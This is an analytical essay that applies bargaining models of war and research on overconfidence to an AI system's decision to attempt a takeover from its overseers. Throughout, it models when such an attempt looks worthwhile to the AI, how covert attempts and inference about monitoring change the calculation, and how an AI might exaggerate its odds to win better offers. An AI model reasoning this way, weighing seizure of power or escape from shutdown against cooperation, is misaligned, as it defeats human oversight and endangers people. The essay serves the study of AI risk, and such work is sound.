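# Misperception, overconfidence and bounded rationality in AI conflict decisions

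## Background: bargaining, costs and the decision to seize power

A takeover attempt is an action by one or more AI systems meant to seize lasting control from humans, whether or not it succeeds. An AI's decision to make one depends on what it wants, what it can do and what it believes about its chances. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its overseers (the people and institutions that can restrict it, retrain it, shut it down or make it offers) might move against them because it wrongly expects to win. Overseers can also misjudge the AI's chances. They may refuse a concession that would have prevented conflict, or leave a weak point unguarded because they think no AI could exploit it.

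There is no record of AI systems choosing conflict, so most of the theory comes from research on war between states. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often leaders fight because of false beliefs, and they have a simple model that shows when a false belief can cause a war.

### The puzzle of costly conflict

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly but still recur. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division of territory or power the war produces, and both would have been better off because they would have avoided the loss of lives and money. To explain a war, we therefore have to identify what stopped the two sides from settling, not just what one side stood to gain from fighting.

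Fearon sorts the usual explanations for war into three groups. Leaders may be irrational, with biases that lead them to neglect the costs of war or misjudge how their actions will bring it about. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or leaders may be rational, weigh the costs and risks, and still fail to reach a deal. His article is about this third group, as is much of the formal work since. *Causes of War*, a survey of that work by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), lists "no misperceptions or bounded rationality" among its simplifying assumptions. Errors of judgement belong mostly to the first group, which this work sets aside.

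Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to either player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

### The bargaining range

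Now let an AI and its overseers be the players. The prize is whatever both want and cannot both have, such as computing power, money, or the final say over what the AI does next. Give it a size of 1. Let p be the AI's true chance of winning if the two sides fight, cA the cost of fighting to the AI and cH the cost to the overseers. The winner takes the whole prize and both sides pay their costs. On average, fighting is then worth

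- p − cA to the AI
- 1 − p − cH to the overseers

The AI prefers any share larger than p − cA to a fight. The overseers will accept the AI having a share x if the remainder, 1 − x, is more than they would get from fighting, which means x < p + cH. Both sides therefore prefer any share between p − cA and p + cH to fighting. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width cA + cH, so the costs of conflict make room for a deal.

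If the AI has a one in four chance of winning (p = 0.25) and each side's costs are a tenth of the prize (cA = cH = 0.10), the bargaining range runs from 0.15 to 0.35 of the prize.

Costs are measured as fractions of the prize, so, as Fearon points out, a side with little to gain from victory has a large c even if it expects hardly any damage. The AI's cost, cA, covers only what the fight itself uses up. It leaves out what the AI had before and forfeits if it loses, because the gamble already accounts for that by giving the loser a share of zero. A fight need not involve weapons. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats disagreement between humans and AI as the state of affairs that follows when the two stop cooperating.

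The result assumes that there is a true p, even if neither side knows it, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that this happens often, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another.

### The attempt threshold

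The range shows which deals are possible. An AI deciding whether to act faces a narrower comparison, between fighting and what it will get if it does not fight. Call that peaceful share s; it includes any offer the AI expects the overseers to honour. Let pA be the AI's own estimate of its chance. An attempt looks worthwhile to the AI when pA − cA is greater than s, or

pA > s + cA

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold, the believed chance of success above which the AI prefers an attempt to its peaceful share. The true chance of success, p, does not appear in the threshold. The AI decides whether to make an attempt based on its belief, so p affects only the outcome if it does.

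If the AI gets 0.05 without fighting and its costs are 0.10, its threshold for trying to seize power is a 0.15 chance of success. An AI that correctly puts its chance at 0.25 would try. If the overseers raise its share to 0.20, the threshold rises to 0.30, and the same AI would try only if it overestimated its chance by more than 0.05. Overestimation matters when it raises the AI's estimate above the threshold, and a small error can do that when the true chance is just below it.

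How much an AI gains from cooperating depends heavily on how likely it thinks shutdown is. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns the same reward in every period until humans shut it down. Suppose it values next period's reward at 99% of today's and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and permanently escaping shutdown is worth about 99, minus the cost of the confrontation. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI in this model cannot misjudge its odds. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that confrontation has no other cost. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if it puts its chance of success above 50/99, or roughly 0.51. If the risk of shutdown is 5% per period, cooperation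 is worth only about 17 periods of reward, and the threshold drops to 0.17.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AI systems to cooperate, reaches the same threshold by considering what overseers would have to offer. An AI that cares only about its average payoff and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe will cooperate only for more than half of the universe's resources. This is the case where cA is zero. The required payment depends on the AI's belief, so if its true chance were 5%, the overseers would still have to pay as if it were 50%.

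### When the two sides disagree about the odds

So far only the AI has had an opinion. Let pH be the overseers' estimate of the AI's chance of winning, the same event that pA describes. The AI will demand at least pA − cA. The overseers will offer at most pH + cH. No deal exists when the demand exceeds the offer, and rearranging gives the condition in its most useful form:

pA − pH > cA + cH

The belief gap is the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning minus the overseers' estimate of that chance. Bargaining cannot prevent conflict when this gap exceeds the combined costs of fighting.

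Suppose that in the earlier case, where the AI's true chance of winning is 0.25 and fighting costs each side 0.10, the AI believes its chance is 0.60 and the overseers believe it is 0.10. The AI would rather fight than hold less than 0.50, and the overseers would rather fight than let it hold more than 0.20. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.50, which is more than the total costs of 0.20. The AI expects to get 0.50 from fighting and the overseers expect 0.80, which adds up to 1.30 from a prize of 1. Fighting is actually worth 0.15 to the AI and 0.65 to the overseers. When each side expects to gain more from fighting than from settling, scholars of war call it mutual optimism.

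The same costs with other beliefs give different results:

| AI's belief about its chance | Overseers' belief about it | AI demands at least | Overseers offer at most | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes, barely |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |

In the worked example, the AI's mistake alone would have ruled out a deal, but the overseers' smaller mistake alone would not have. In the bottom row, both sides overestimate the AI's chance of winning by 0.35, yet a peaceful deal still exists because their estimates agree. The deal is bad for the overseers, who would give up at least half the prize to an opponent with a one-in-four chance of winning.

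### Applying the model to AI and humanity

The philosopher Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate others' actions and plan around them, and have roughly human-level power. He intends the analysis to cover a single agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a coalition of different ones, so the AI systems need not form a state or even a single organisation.

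Goldstein considers only a limited range of AI power because systems much weaker than humans pose little risk whatever they want, and a bargaining model is of little interest for vastly stronger ones. He compares the latter case to people stepping on ant-hills, since the costs of conflict shrink as the disparity grows. In the notation used here, p approaches 1 and cA approaches 0, so the AI demands nearly everything. Between these extremes, both sides have something to lose and a real decision to make, and a mistaken estimate can change what they do.

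Other writers have applied the model's logic beyond that limit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI stronger than humanity that chooses between trade and theft, and cooperates when humans can credibly punish misbehaviour. Mohseni is more pessimistic about how long such leverage lasts, because as an AI becomes more capable, a given cost imposed by humans becomes a smaller fraction of what it can produce. He also shows that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed. At p = 0.90 and costs of 0.10 each, for example, the bargaining range runs from 0.80 to 1.00, so the overseers keep at most a fifth of the prize.

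Goldstein instead writes the cost of war as the share d of the prize that fighting destroys. An AI with an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the prize expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and it attacks if it currently holds less. When both sides agree on the odds, the range of peaceful settlements is 0.40 to 0.60, the same as with additive costs of 0.10 each. When their beliefs diverge, a settlement becomes impossible once the gap exceeds d/(1 − d), here 0.25, compared with 0.20 under additive costs. Additive costs keep the arithmetic simpler, and the choice makes no important difference.

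A more consequential assumption is that both parties "by and large act rationally in pursuit of their goals". Goldstein calls this a worst-case analysis, meaning that war may come even if both sides act rationally. This leaves mainly the causes of war that Fearon thinks can operate between rational actors. Private information leads to war when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve (how much loss it will accept before giving in) that the other does not, and has reason to bluff or conceal them. A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides now but one would have reason to break it later, for instance because it is growing stronger. Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between humans and AI, but some of his reasons for expecting disagreement about the odds are already hard to reconcile with the assumption of rationality. If the parties are not rational,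 pA and pH can be wrong in ways that sharing information would not correct.

### What counts as an error

A single outcome is weak evidence of how well an AI judged its chances, so a failed attempt is not necessarily a mistake. The AI with a threshold of 0.15 and a correctly estimated 0.25 chance of success will make the attempt, and three times in four it will lose. Observers would probably then call it overconfident, even though its estimate was accurate. An AI that believes its chance is 0.60 when it is really 0.25 will still win one time in four, and nobody may ever notice that it misjudged.

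A taste for risk is also not an error about the facts. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-averse agent would accept a smaller guaranteed payoff instead of the gamble, and a risk-seeking agent would require a larger one. An AI that knows its chance of winning is 0.25 and still turns down a guaranteed payoff of 0.30 is risk-seeking. Fearon likens a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

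There is some direct evidence about AI systems' attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure amount at which a model became indifferent. Among OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, close to the gamble's average of 10. Newer models were generally closer to risk neutrality, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 more cautious still. Risk neutrality is therefore a reasonable default for the threshold s + cA, but only a default, because all the gambles had even odds and, as Mikaelson and colleagues warn, choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent with real consequences at stake.

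Hostile goals create the conflict over the prize, but they do not determine whether the two sides settle it. An AI that wants everything may still accept a settlement worth 0.20 if it correctly estimates that fighting is worth 0.15. At the other extreme, Saklakov models an aligned AI as one with an enormous cost of confrontation. If cA is greater than 1, the attempt threshold is also above 1, so even an AI certain of victory would not try to seize power.

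Distrust is the hardest to tell apart from error. Forethought separates the AI's belief about its chance of winning from its belief about whether humans will keep their promises. Suppose both sides put the AI's chance of winning, p, at 0.25, and the AI would settle for a guaranteed 0.15. Suppose also that the AI gives the overseers only a 40% chance of keeping their word and expects nothing if they break it. It then needs a promise of at least 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, but the overseers will offer at most 0.35. The deal fails even though both sides agree on the odds of winning. If the AI is right to doubt the overseers, this is a commitment problem. If they would have kept their word, the AI has misjudged them, and a better estimate of its own strength would not have helped.

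## When disagreement about the odds is irrational

If two sides disagree about the odds by more than the combined costs of fighting, the disagreement blocks a deal, whatever its source. But the source determines whether an AI system and its overseers could close the gap by sharing what they know.

### Where conflicting estimates come from

Fearon gives three reasons why two states might hold incompatible estimates of who would win a war. Emotional commitments can bias leaders, as when they believe nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. The world is complex, so military analysts in different countries can study the same weapons and tactics and disagree about how a battle would go. Finally, leaders can have private information about their own forces and plans, their population's patience, or what a third country will do.

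By the strict definition of rationality that Fearon uses, only private information can make rational leaders disagree. He takes the argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it. The mathematician Robert Aumann drew a further consequence: rational agents cannot "agree to disagree". If they hold different estimates, it cannot be common knowledge between them that they do and that both are rational. (A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.)

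Disagreement about a complex world can be a failure of rationality even when nobody has made an obvious blunder. Perfectly rational analysts who read the same file on a new weapon would extract everything it implies and reach the same conclusion. If two competent analysts read it and disagree, they have coped differently with a problem that was too hard for them. Fearon, citing the economist Herbert Simon, classes this as bounded rationality, in which limits of time, memory or computing power keep people from fully using the information they have. He still finds the explanation entirely plausible.

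The historian Geoffrey Blainey made mutual optimism famous as a cause of war. Fearon points out that much of Blainey's account is not rationalist, although later scholars often treated it that way. Blainey attributes leaders' confidence to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and he blames patriotic fervour, crowd psychology and the habit of listening to yes-men. The theory was therefore partly about irrational moods from the start, and whether mutual optimism could cause a war without them is a separate question.

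Fearon argues that private information should not lead to war unless leaders have a reason to bluff or conceal. Leaders who know that the enemy has secrets should distrust their own estimates, and both sides could gain by sharing what they know. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far recent reforms had improved its untested army, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced these advantages. Fearon presents this mainly as a case of private information. He also quotes the historian Ian Nish, who reports that many Russians had a derisory view of the Japanese military and suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged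 it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the Russian misjudgment came from contempt and how much from ignorance.

### The dice game

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses a game of dice to show that an intuitive account of mutual optimism is incomplete. In that account, each side privately sees good news about itself, so both expect to win.

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. They announce at the same moment whether they want to play. If both agree, the higher number wins. The winner gets 1, the loser loses 1, a tie is worth 0, and each player also pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either refuses, both get 0.

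Suppose Alice thinks only about her own die and treats Bob's as equally likely to show any number. With a 4, she beats three of his six possible numbers and loses to two, so playing is worth 1/6 before the cost. With a 3, it is worth −1/6. She therefore plays on a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob thinks the same way, they play whenever both roll 4 or higher, and each expects to win.

But they play only if Bob agrees too, so Alice should consider what she can infer from his agreement. Even a naive Bob refuses with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4 and should refuse. Bob can work this out and should also refuse with a 4. Anyone who still agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and nobody should play on a 5 either. If only players with a 6 agree, they are certain to tie and would pay the cost for nothing, so neither player ever agrees.

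The table gives the value to Alice of playing, before the cost, as she thinks harder about when Bob would agree:

| Alice's roll | Bob plays on any number | Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays on 5 or 6 | Bob plays only on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

An AI's hidden advantage might be a security flaw that its overseers have not found, and theirs might be a monitor that the AI does not know about. If both sides had to agree to a fight, each side's willingness would be a sign to the other that it had missed something.

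### The no-war theorem

Fey and Ramsay generalise the dice game into a theorem about any conflict that meets these conditions:

- Both sides have a common prior. They start from the same probabilities for every possible situation, so their beliefs differ only because their information does.
- Both draw every conclusion that their information allows.
- War is a public event, so both sides know when it is about to happen.
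- Fighting is more costly than settling.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either can choose a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on the facts, such as who is stronger, but not on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.

Under these conditions, war does not occur in any equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can, given its own information and the other side's strategy.

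The proof uses the earlier notation, where p is the AI's true chance of winning, s is its share without a fight, and cA and cH are the two sides' costs of fighting. Let W be the set of all situations in which the two sides would fight. In each of them, the AI must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, or it would have settled. Averaged over W, this gives p ≥ s + cA. Likewise, the overseers' choice to fight gives 1 − p ≥ (1 − s) + cH. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + cA + cH, which is impossible if fighting has any cost. The averages can be added only because both sides use the same probabilities, by the common prior, and average over the same set W, because war is public.

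Parties with a common prior can still disagree, as Fey and Ramsay (2005) show with small examples in *The Common Priors Assumption*. In one example, recast here for an AI, there are six equally likely situations, and the AI would win in situations 1 and 2. Situation 2 is the true one. The AI can narrow the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and the overseers can narrow them to 2, 3 and 5, so both put the AI's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that situation 3 is false. The AI's estimate stays at 1/3, but the overseers' estimate rises to 1/2. Both have responded rationally to the same news, so a widening gap between an AI's estimate and its overseers' would not prove that either had made a mistake.

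### Errors that preserve peace and errors that do not

Fey and Ramsay then ask how irrational actors can be before the theorem fails. Their simplest example has two possible situations, and a message announces only one of them. Suppose an AI receives an alert whenever nobody is monitoring it and hears nothing when somebody is. A fully rational AI would infer from the silence that it is being watched. An inattentive one learns only from explicit messages, so it takes in the good news that nobody is watching but, when no alert comes, considers both situations possible.

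Their second theorem shows that errors like this do not lead to war if everything else stays the same and both sides meet two conditions. Neither side may ever rule out the true situation, which Fey and Ramsay call being "nondeluded". Each side's information must also be nested, meaning that the sets of possibilities it considers in any two situations either do not overlap or one contains the other. The inattentive AI meets both conditions. With an alert it considers only "unmonitored", and without one it considers both "monitored" and "unmonitored", a set that contains the first. Its picture of the world is too coarse, but the averaging in the proof still works because the sets are nested.

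Breaking the first condition can lead to war. If an AI has ruled out the true situation, in which it is sure to lose, it can be confident of victory while its overseers are rightly confident of their own.

The error is less obvious when the sets of situations a reasoner considers possible overlap. In a counterexample from Fey and Ramsay's appendix, with the AI as the flawed reasoner, there are four situations with probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. The AI would lose in situations 1 and 3 and win in 2 and 4. It recognises situations 2 and 4 when they occur, but in situation 1 it thinks that either 1 or 2 could be true, and in situation 3 it thinks that either 2 or 3 could be. In both cases it puts its chance of winning at 3/5. The overseers know only that one of the first three situations holds, so they put their own chance at 4/7. Both sides expect to win, and if fighting costs each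 of them less than 1/14 of the prize, both would rather fight than split it evenly. The AI always considers the true situation possible, but it lets the hope that situation 2 is true raise its estimate in both of the situations in which it would lose. If it had noticed less in situation 3 and considered all of the first three situations possible, its estimate there would have been 3/7, and it would have preferred the even split.

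The theorem is only partly reassuring about bounded rationality. Players can be careless with evidence, but the theorem assumes that each correctly anticipates when the other will fight. It would not apply to an AI that misread both the facts and its overseers' strategy.

### Differing priors

Another way to model stubborn disagreement is to drop the common prior, so that the two sides reason flawlessly but start from different probabilities. Fey and Ramsay prove that this is equivalent to the previous approach. For any finite game between players who share a prior but process information imperfectly, there is a game between rational players with different priors in which every action has the same expected value in corresponding situations. The reverse also holds. Nobody could therefore tell from an AI's choices alone whether it had mishandled its evidence or had started from different assumptions.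 Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two approaches largely a matter of taste, but they prefer imperfect processing because it explains where the disagreement comes from.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model a war as a random walk, in which fortunes shift step by step until one side wins, and let the two nations bargain as they fight. One basic cause of war in the model is that the nations have different priors about who would win if they fought to the end. Fighting also settles disagreements, so a later dispute is less likely to turn into armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. If war does break out again, it is likely to be shorter when the previous war was long and costly.

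Fey and Ramsay objected in their 2005 comment that differing priors explain too little. Education, culture and experience all count as information, so it is unclear what else priors could reflect. They argue that saying nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* that their approach is useful for studying how rational actors who disagree might settle their differences through war. The model's lesson about learning is less comforting for takeover attempts than for wars between states. States can fight a limited war, revise their estimates and make peace. A successful takeover, by definition, gives the AI lasting control, so the overseers would learn that they had been wrong too late to act on it.

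### Can either side impose peace?

The political scientists Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the no-war theorem's result has nothing to do with optimism. They attribute it to the theorem's assumptions that either side can impose peace on the other and that the terms of peace do not depend on what the sides do in the crisis.

Slantchev and Tarar's clearest example involves no uncertainty. Two sides have an even chance of winning, and each would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives one side 0.80 and the other 0.20. The second side would rather fight, and both sides know it. War still does not happen, because the rules of the game let the first side choose the settlement and give the second no way to refuse. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the same rules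 explain the theorem.

The theorem builds on economic results about trading risky assets, where a right of refusal makes sense because anyone who dislikes a bet can turn it down without owing the other party anything. But someone facing an attack can avoid it only by offering terms that the attacker likes at least as much as fighting.

Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which one side makes a single offer and a refusal means war. Suppose the overseers make the offer. The AI is either strong, with a 0.60 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.20 chance, and only the AI knows which. Each side loses 0.10 by fighting, whoever wins. An offer of 0.50 satisfies both types of AI, while an offer of 0.10 satisfies only the weak one. If the overseers think the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.60 to them on average and the high offer 0.50. They therefore make the low offer, and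 half the time this leads to a fight, even though neither side has reasoned badly. The low offer remains their better choice as long as they put the chance that the AI is strong below 2/3.

Slantchev and Tarar call the side making the offer optimistic whenever its estimate of the chance that its opponent is strong is below that cut-off, and they conclude that war occurs in this model if and only if both sides are optimistic. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply that this is true by definition, because the cut-off for optimism is the point at which the low offer becomes worthwhile. Their reply has merit, since the overseers in the example would count as optimistic at a 60% chance that the AI is strong, even though they would think it probably is. Fey and Ramsay also show that the result no longer holds if the other side has even a little uncertainty of its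 own.

Fey and Ramsay also disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about the last moment before a fight. In the example, the AI's refusal reveals that it is strong, and the overseers would now like to raise their offer. Fey and Ramsay argue in their 2007 article that if the sides had a hotline, one of them would use it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a side content with the status quo could then reopen talks whenever the other threatened to attack, and would never need to concede anything. Slantchev and Tarar are more convincing here, since an attacker does not normally wait for its target to finish negotiating.

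### When one side can start the fight alone

Fey and Ramsay's later work drops the requirement that both sides consent to war. Their 2011 paper compares war to the light in an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch it on. An observer who sees two students in a lit office might conclude that the light requires two people, until he passes a lit office with only one person inside.

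Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, develop the idea for conflicts in which either side can start a war and peace needs the agreement of both. They call a side optimistic if, judging only by its own information, it expects more from fighting than from settling. For an AI, this means its estimate is above its attempt threshold. They prove that if either side is optimistic in any situation, every equilibrium without randomised choices carries some risk of war. They also prove that war never requires mutual optimism, because any equilibrium in which war occurs includes war in some situation where at least one side is not optimistic. That remains true of players who ignore bad news, as long as they are nondeluded and their information is nested.

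However, optimists sometimes choose peace and pessimists sometimes fight, because when either side can start a war, a side's decision changes the outcome only if the other side is not already attacking. Each side should therefore consider only its chances in that case. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a country with a good defence against a new weapon expects to win 57% of the time overall, but its advantage comes entirely from beating countries that have the weapon, which attack anyway. Against countries without the weapon, its chances are only even, so it prefers peace.

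In another example, each country is equally likely to be any of three types, two of them sound and one vulnerable. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time, and all other contests are even, so a sound country wins 55% of the time on average. If war costs each side 0.10, fighting is worth 0.45 to a sound country, less than the 0.50 it gets from peace, so nobody is optimistic. One equilibrium is peaceful. In a second equilibrium, each sound country expects other sound countries to attack, so its own choice matters only if its opponent is vulnerable. War against a vulnerable opponent is worth 0.55, so it attacks too. War breaks out in eight of the nine possible pairings.

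The same reasoning could apply to an AI that expects its overseers to move against it whenever their position is strong. Holding back would then preserve peace only when their position is weak, which is when acting against them looks most promising. The AI could therefore decide to act even if it was pessimistic about its overall chances.

### Which case a takeover attempt resembles

An AI can attempt a takeover without anyone's consent. Overseers who would prefer to settle must offer enough in advance, because they cannot choose a settlement once the attempt is under way. In this respect, an attempt is much more like a war that one side can start than like the dice game. The overseers can also start a confrontation on their own, for example by shutting the AI down.

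An attempt may also be secret, in which case another condition of the no-war theorem fails. In the dice game, Alice learns something from Bob's agreement to play. An AI that acts covertly never asks for agreement, so it gets no such warning. The overseers cannot learn from the AI's willingness to fight either, because they do not know that a fight has begun. At most, the AI can infer something from not having been stopped yet, but this evidence is ambiguous because the overseers may have missed the danger or may be relying on defences that the AI has not found.

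The AI's optimism can be enough to cause an attempt even when the overseers judge the odds correctly. The overseers' estimate affects the AI's decision only through their actions, such as the share they offer or the defences they build.

Errors that are harmless when both sides must consent to fight can also cause a conflict when one side can start it alone. The AI described earlier receives an alert when nobody is monitoring it, but does not infer from the absence of an alert that somebody is. In this example, its chance of a successful takeover is 0.40 without monitoring and 0.10 with it, the two cases are equally likely beforehand, and it will attempt a takeover if it puts its chance above 0.15. When somebody is monitoring it, a fully rational AI would infer this from the silence, put its chance at 0.10 and make no attempt. The inattentive AI averages the two cases, arrives at 0.25 and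 makes an attempt that will probably fail. It is nondeluded and its information is nested, so it meets the conditions on reasoning in Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem. The theorem does not guarantee peace here because it assumes that the other side can refuse to fight.

### Can AI systems and humans share a prior?

The case for a common prior is that whatever makes people's beliefs differ, including schooling and culture, counts as information, so people with exactly the same information would believe the same things. One could extend this to AI by treating its training data as its education. A language model learns largely from human writing, so it begins with much of what people have recorded about computer security, politics and war.

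The extension is doubtful, though. Fey and Ramsay ask what a difference in priors could be if it is not a difference in information. The question is hard to answer for humans, but there is an obvious candidate for AI. Two systems trained on the same data can still generalise differently because their designs, training methods or random starting points differ. These differences affect how a system gets from evidence to belief, and are not facts about the world that one system knows and the other lacks. An AI and a human may differ in this respect much more than two people do. Copies of a single model come much closer to sharing a prior, so several copies might agree with one another about their chances while all disagreeing with their overseers.

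Experience can narrow the differences between people who start with different priors. Generals have a long record of wars to argue over, but no AI has ever taken over, so estimates of the odds rest heavily on judgement about unfamiliar events, and there is little evidence to bring those estimates closer together.

The proofs also assume that each side knows which situations the other can tell apart. Overseers would have to know, for instance, whether an AI can distinguish a test from real use, and the AI would have to know which of its actions the overseers can see. Without this knowledge, each side could misinterpret the other's behaviour even if both started from identical priors.

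Harsanyi's argument suggests a test for a particular disagreement. If an AI and its overseers examined all the same evidence and still gave different odds, private information could not be the explanation. Running the test in full would be risky, because the overseers would have to reveal their defences to the system they were defending against. They would also have to trust the AI to report its real estimate, when an AI that hoped for a better offer would have a reason to exaggerate its odds.

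## Overconfidence and the evidence from human wars

Historians and political scientists often attribute irrational disagreements about the odds to overconfidence, a systematic tendency to overestimate one's chances, rank or knowledge. Psychologists use the word for several different mistakes, one of which can make a takeover attempt less likely.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separate three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one:

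- Overestimation is thinking that one's ability, performance, control or chance of success is greater than it is. A student who believes he answered five quiz questions correctly, when he answered three, has overestimated his score. An AI would do the same if it thought it could complete eight of the ten steps of an escape unnoticed and could really complete five.
- Overplacement is rating oneself too highly against others. An AI might believe that it finds holes in a network faster than the security team closes them, when the team is faster.
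- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. An AI might be 90% sure that its overseers would need between two and four hours to cut its power, when its evidence is consistent with anything from ten minutes to a day.

An AI's chance of winning a takeover attempt depends on how its abilities compare with its overseers' defences. Overplacement, or overrating itself relative to its overseers, therefore directly raises the AI's estimate of that chance. Overestimating its own abilities raises the estimate only if the AI does not overrate the defences by as much.

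Overprecision can raise or lower an AI's estimate of its chance of being the stronger side. Suppose an AI's best guess is that it is one unit of strength weaker than its overseers, and its evidence leaves normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of one unit. The AI then has a 0.16 chance of being stronger. An overprecise AI that thinks the standard deviation is only half a unit puts the chance at 0.02. If the threshold for making an attempt is 0.15, the well-calibrated AI would make one and the overprecise AI would not. But if the AI's best guess is that it is one unit stronger, the same mistake raises its estimate from 0.84 to 0.98. Overprecision is therefore mainly a danger in an AI that already thinks it is stronger.

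People do not make all three errors together. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them both for their scores and for predicting scores accurately. On the hard quizzes, participants got an average of 0.71 questions right but believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they got 8.86 and believed they had got 8.64. They made the opposite errors when comparing themselves with others, rating themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses stay too close to what they expected beforehand. After a surprisingly hard quiz, they overestimate their own score, but not by as much as they overestimate everyone else's.

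A takeover would presumably be hard, but it is difficult to say which of these errors an AI would make, because a takeover differs from a quiz. People who expect to lose a hard quiz forget that the other contestants face the same questions. Overseers do not face the same task as the AI, and their defences are much of what makes a takeover hard.

### Overconfident players in war games

In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and his colleagues looked for a link between overconfidence and attack. Using networked computers, people played the leaders of countries in a dispute and predicted their rank among 200 players, with 1 as the best. Those who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted a rank of about 60 on average, and those who avoided war about 75. The average of all 200 ranks is 100.5, so the players as a whole placed themselves far too high. The players who expected to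 do best tended to do worst, and men were more overconfident than women.

The experiment measured overplacement, the error that bears most directly on the odds of winning. However, *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) acknowledges that players in that war game may have been trying to win rather than choosing the policy they thought most appropriate. In the follow-up, 130 men, mostly students, acted as US president in three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. They were told that there were no right answers. In each crisis they could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. The men who were more confident of success chose more aggressive policies.

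Nobody can know whether an invented policy would have worked, so Johnson and colleagues could measure confidence here but not overconfidence. The men also rated policies they had chosen themselves, and some of their confidence may have come from choosing them. The 2006 experiment is better evidence on overconfidence because its players' predictions could turn out wrong.

Both experiments used students in place of leaders, which weakens them as evidence about war. Leaders have experience and advisers, and they have far more to lose.

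### How well officials judge uncertainty

A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they attended courses at institutions such as the US National War College. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In total, the officials made 63,130 judgements.

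When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were judging facts about the world rather than their own abilities, so the error is mostly overprecision.

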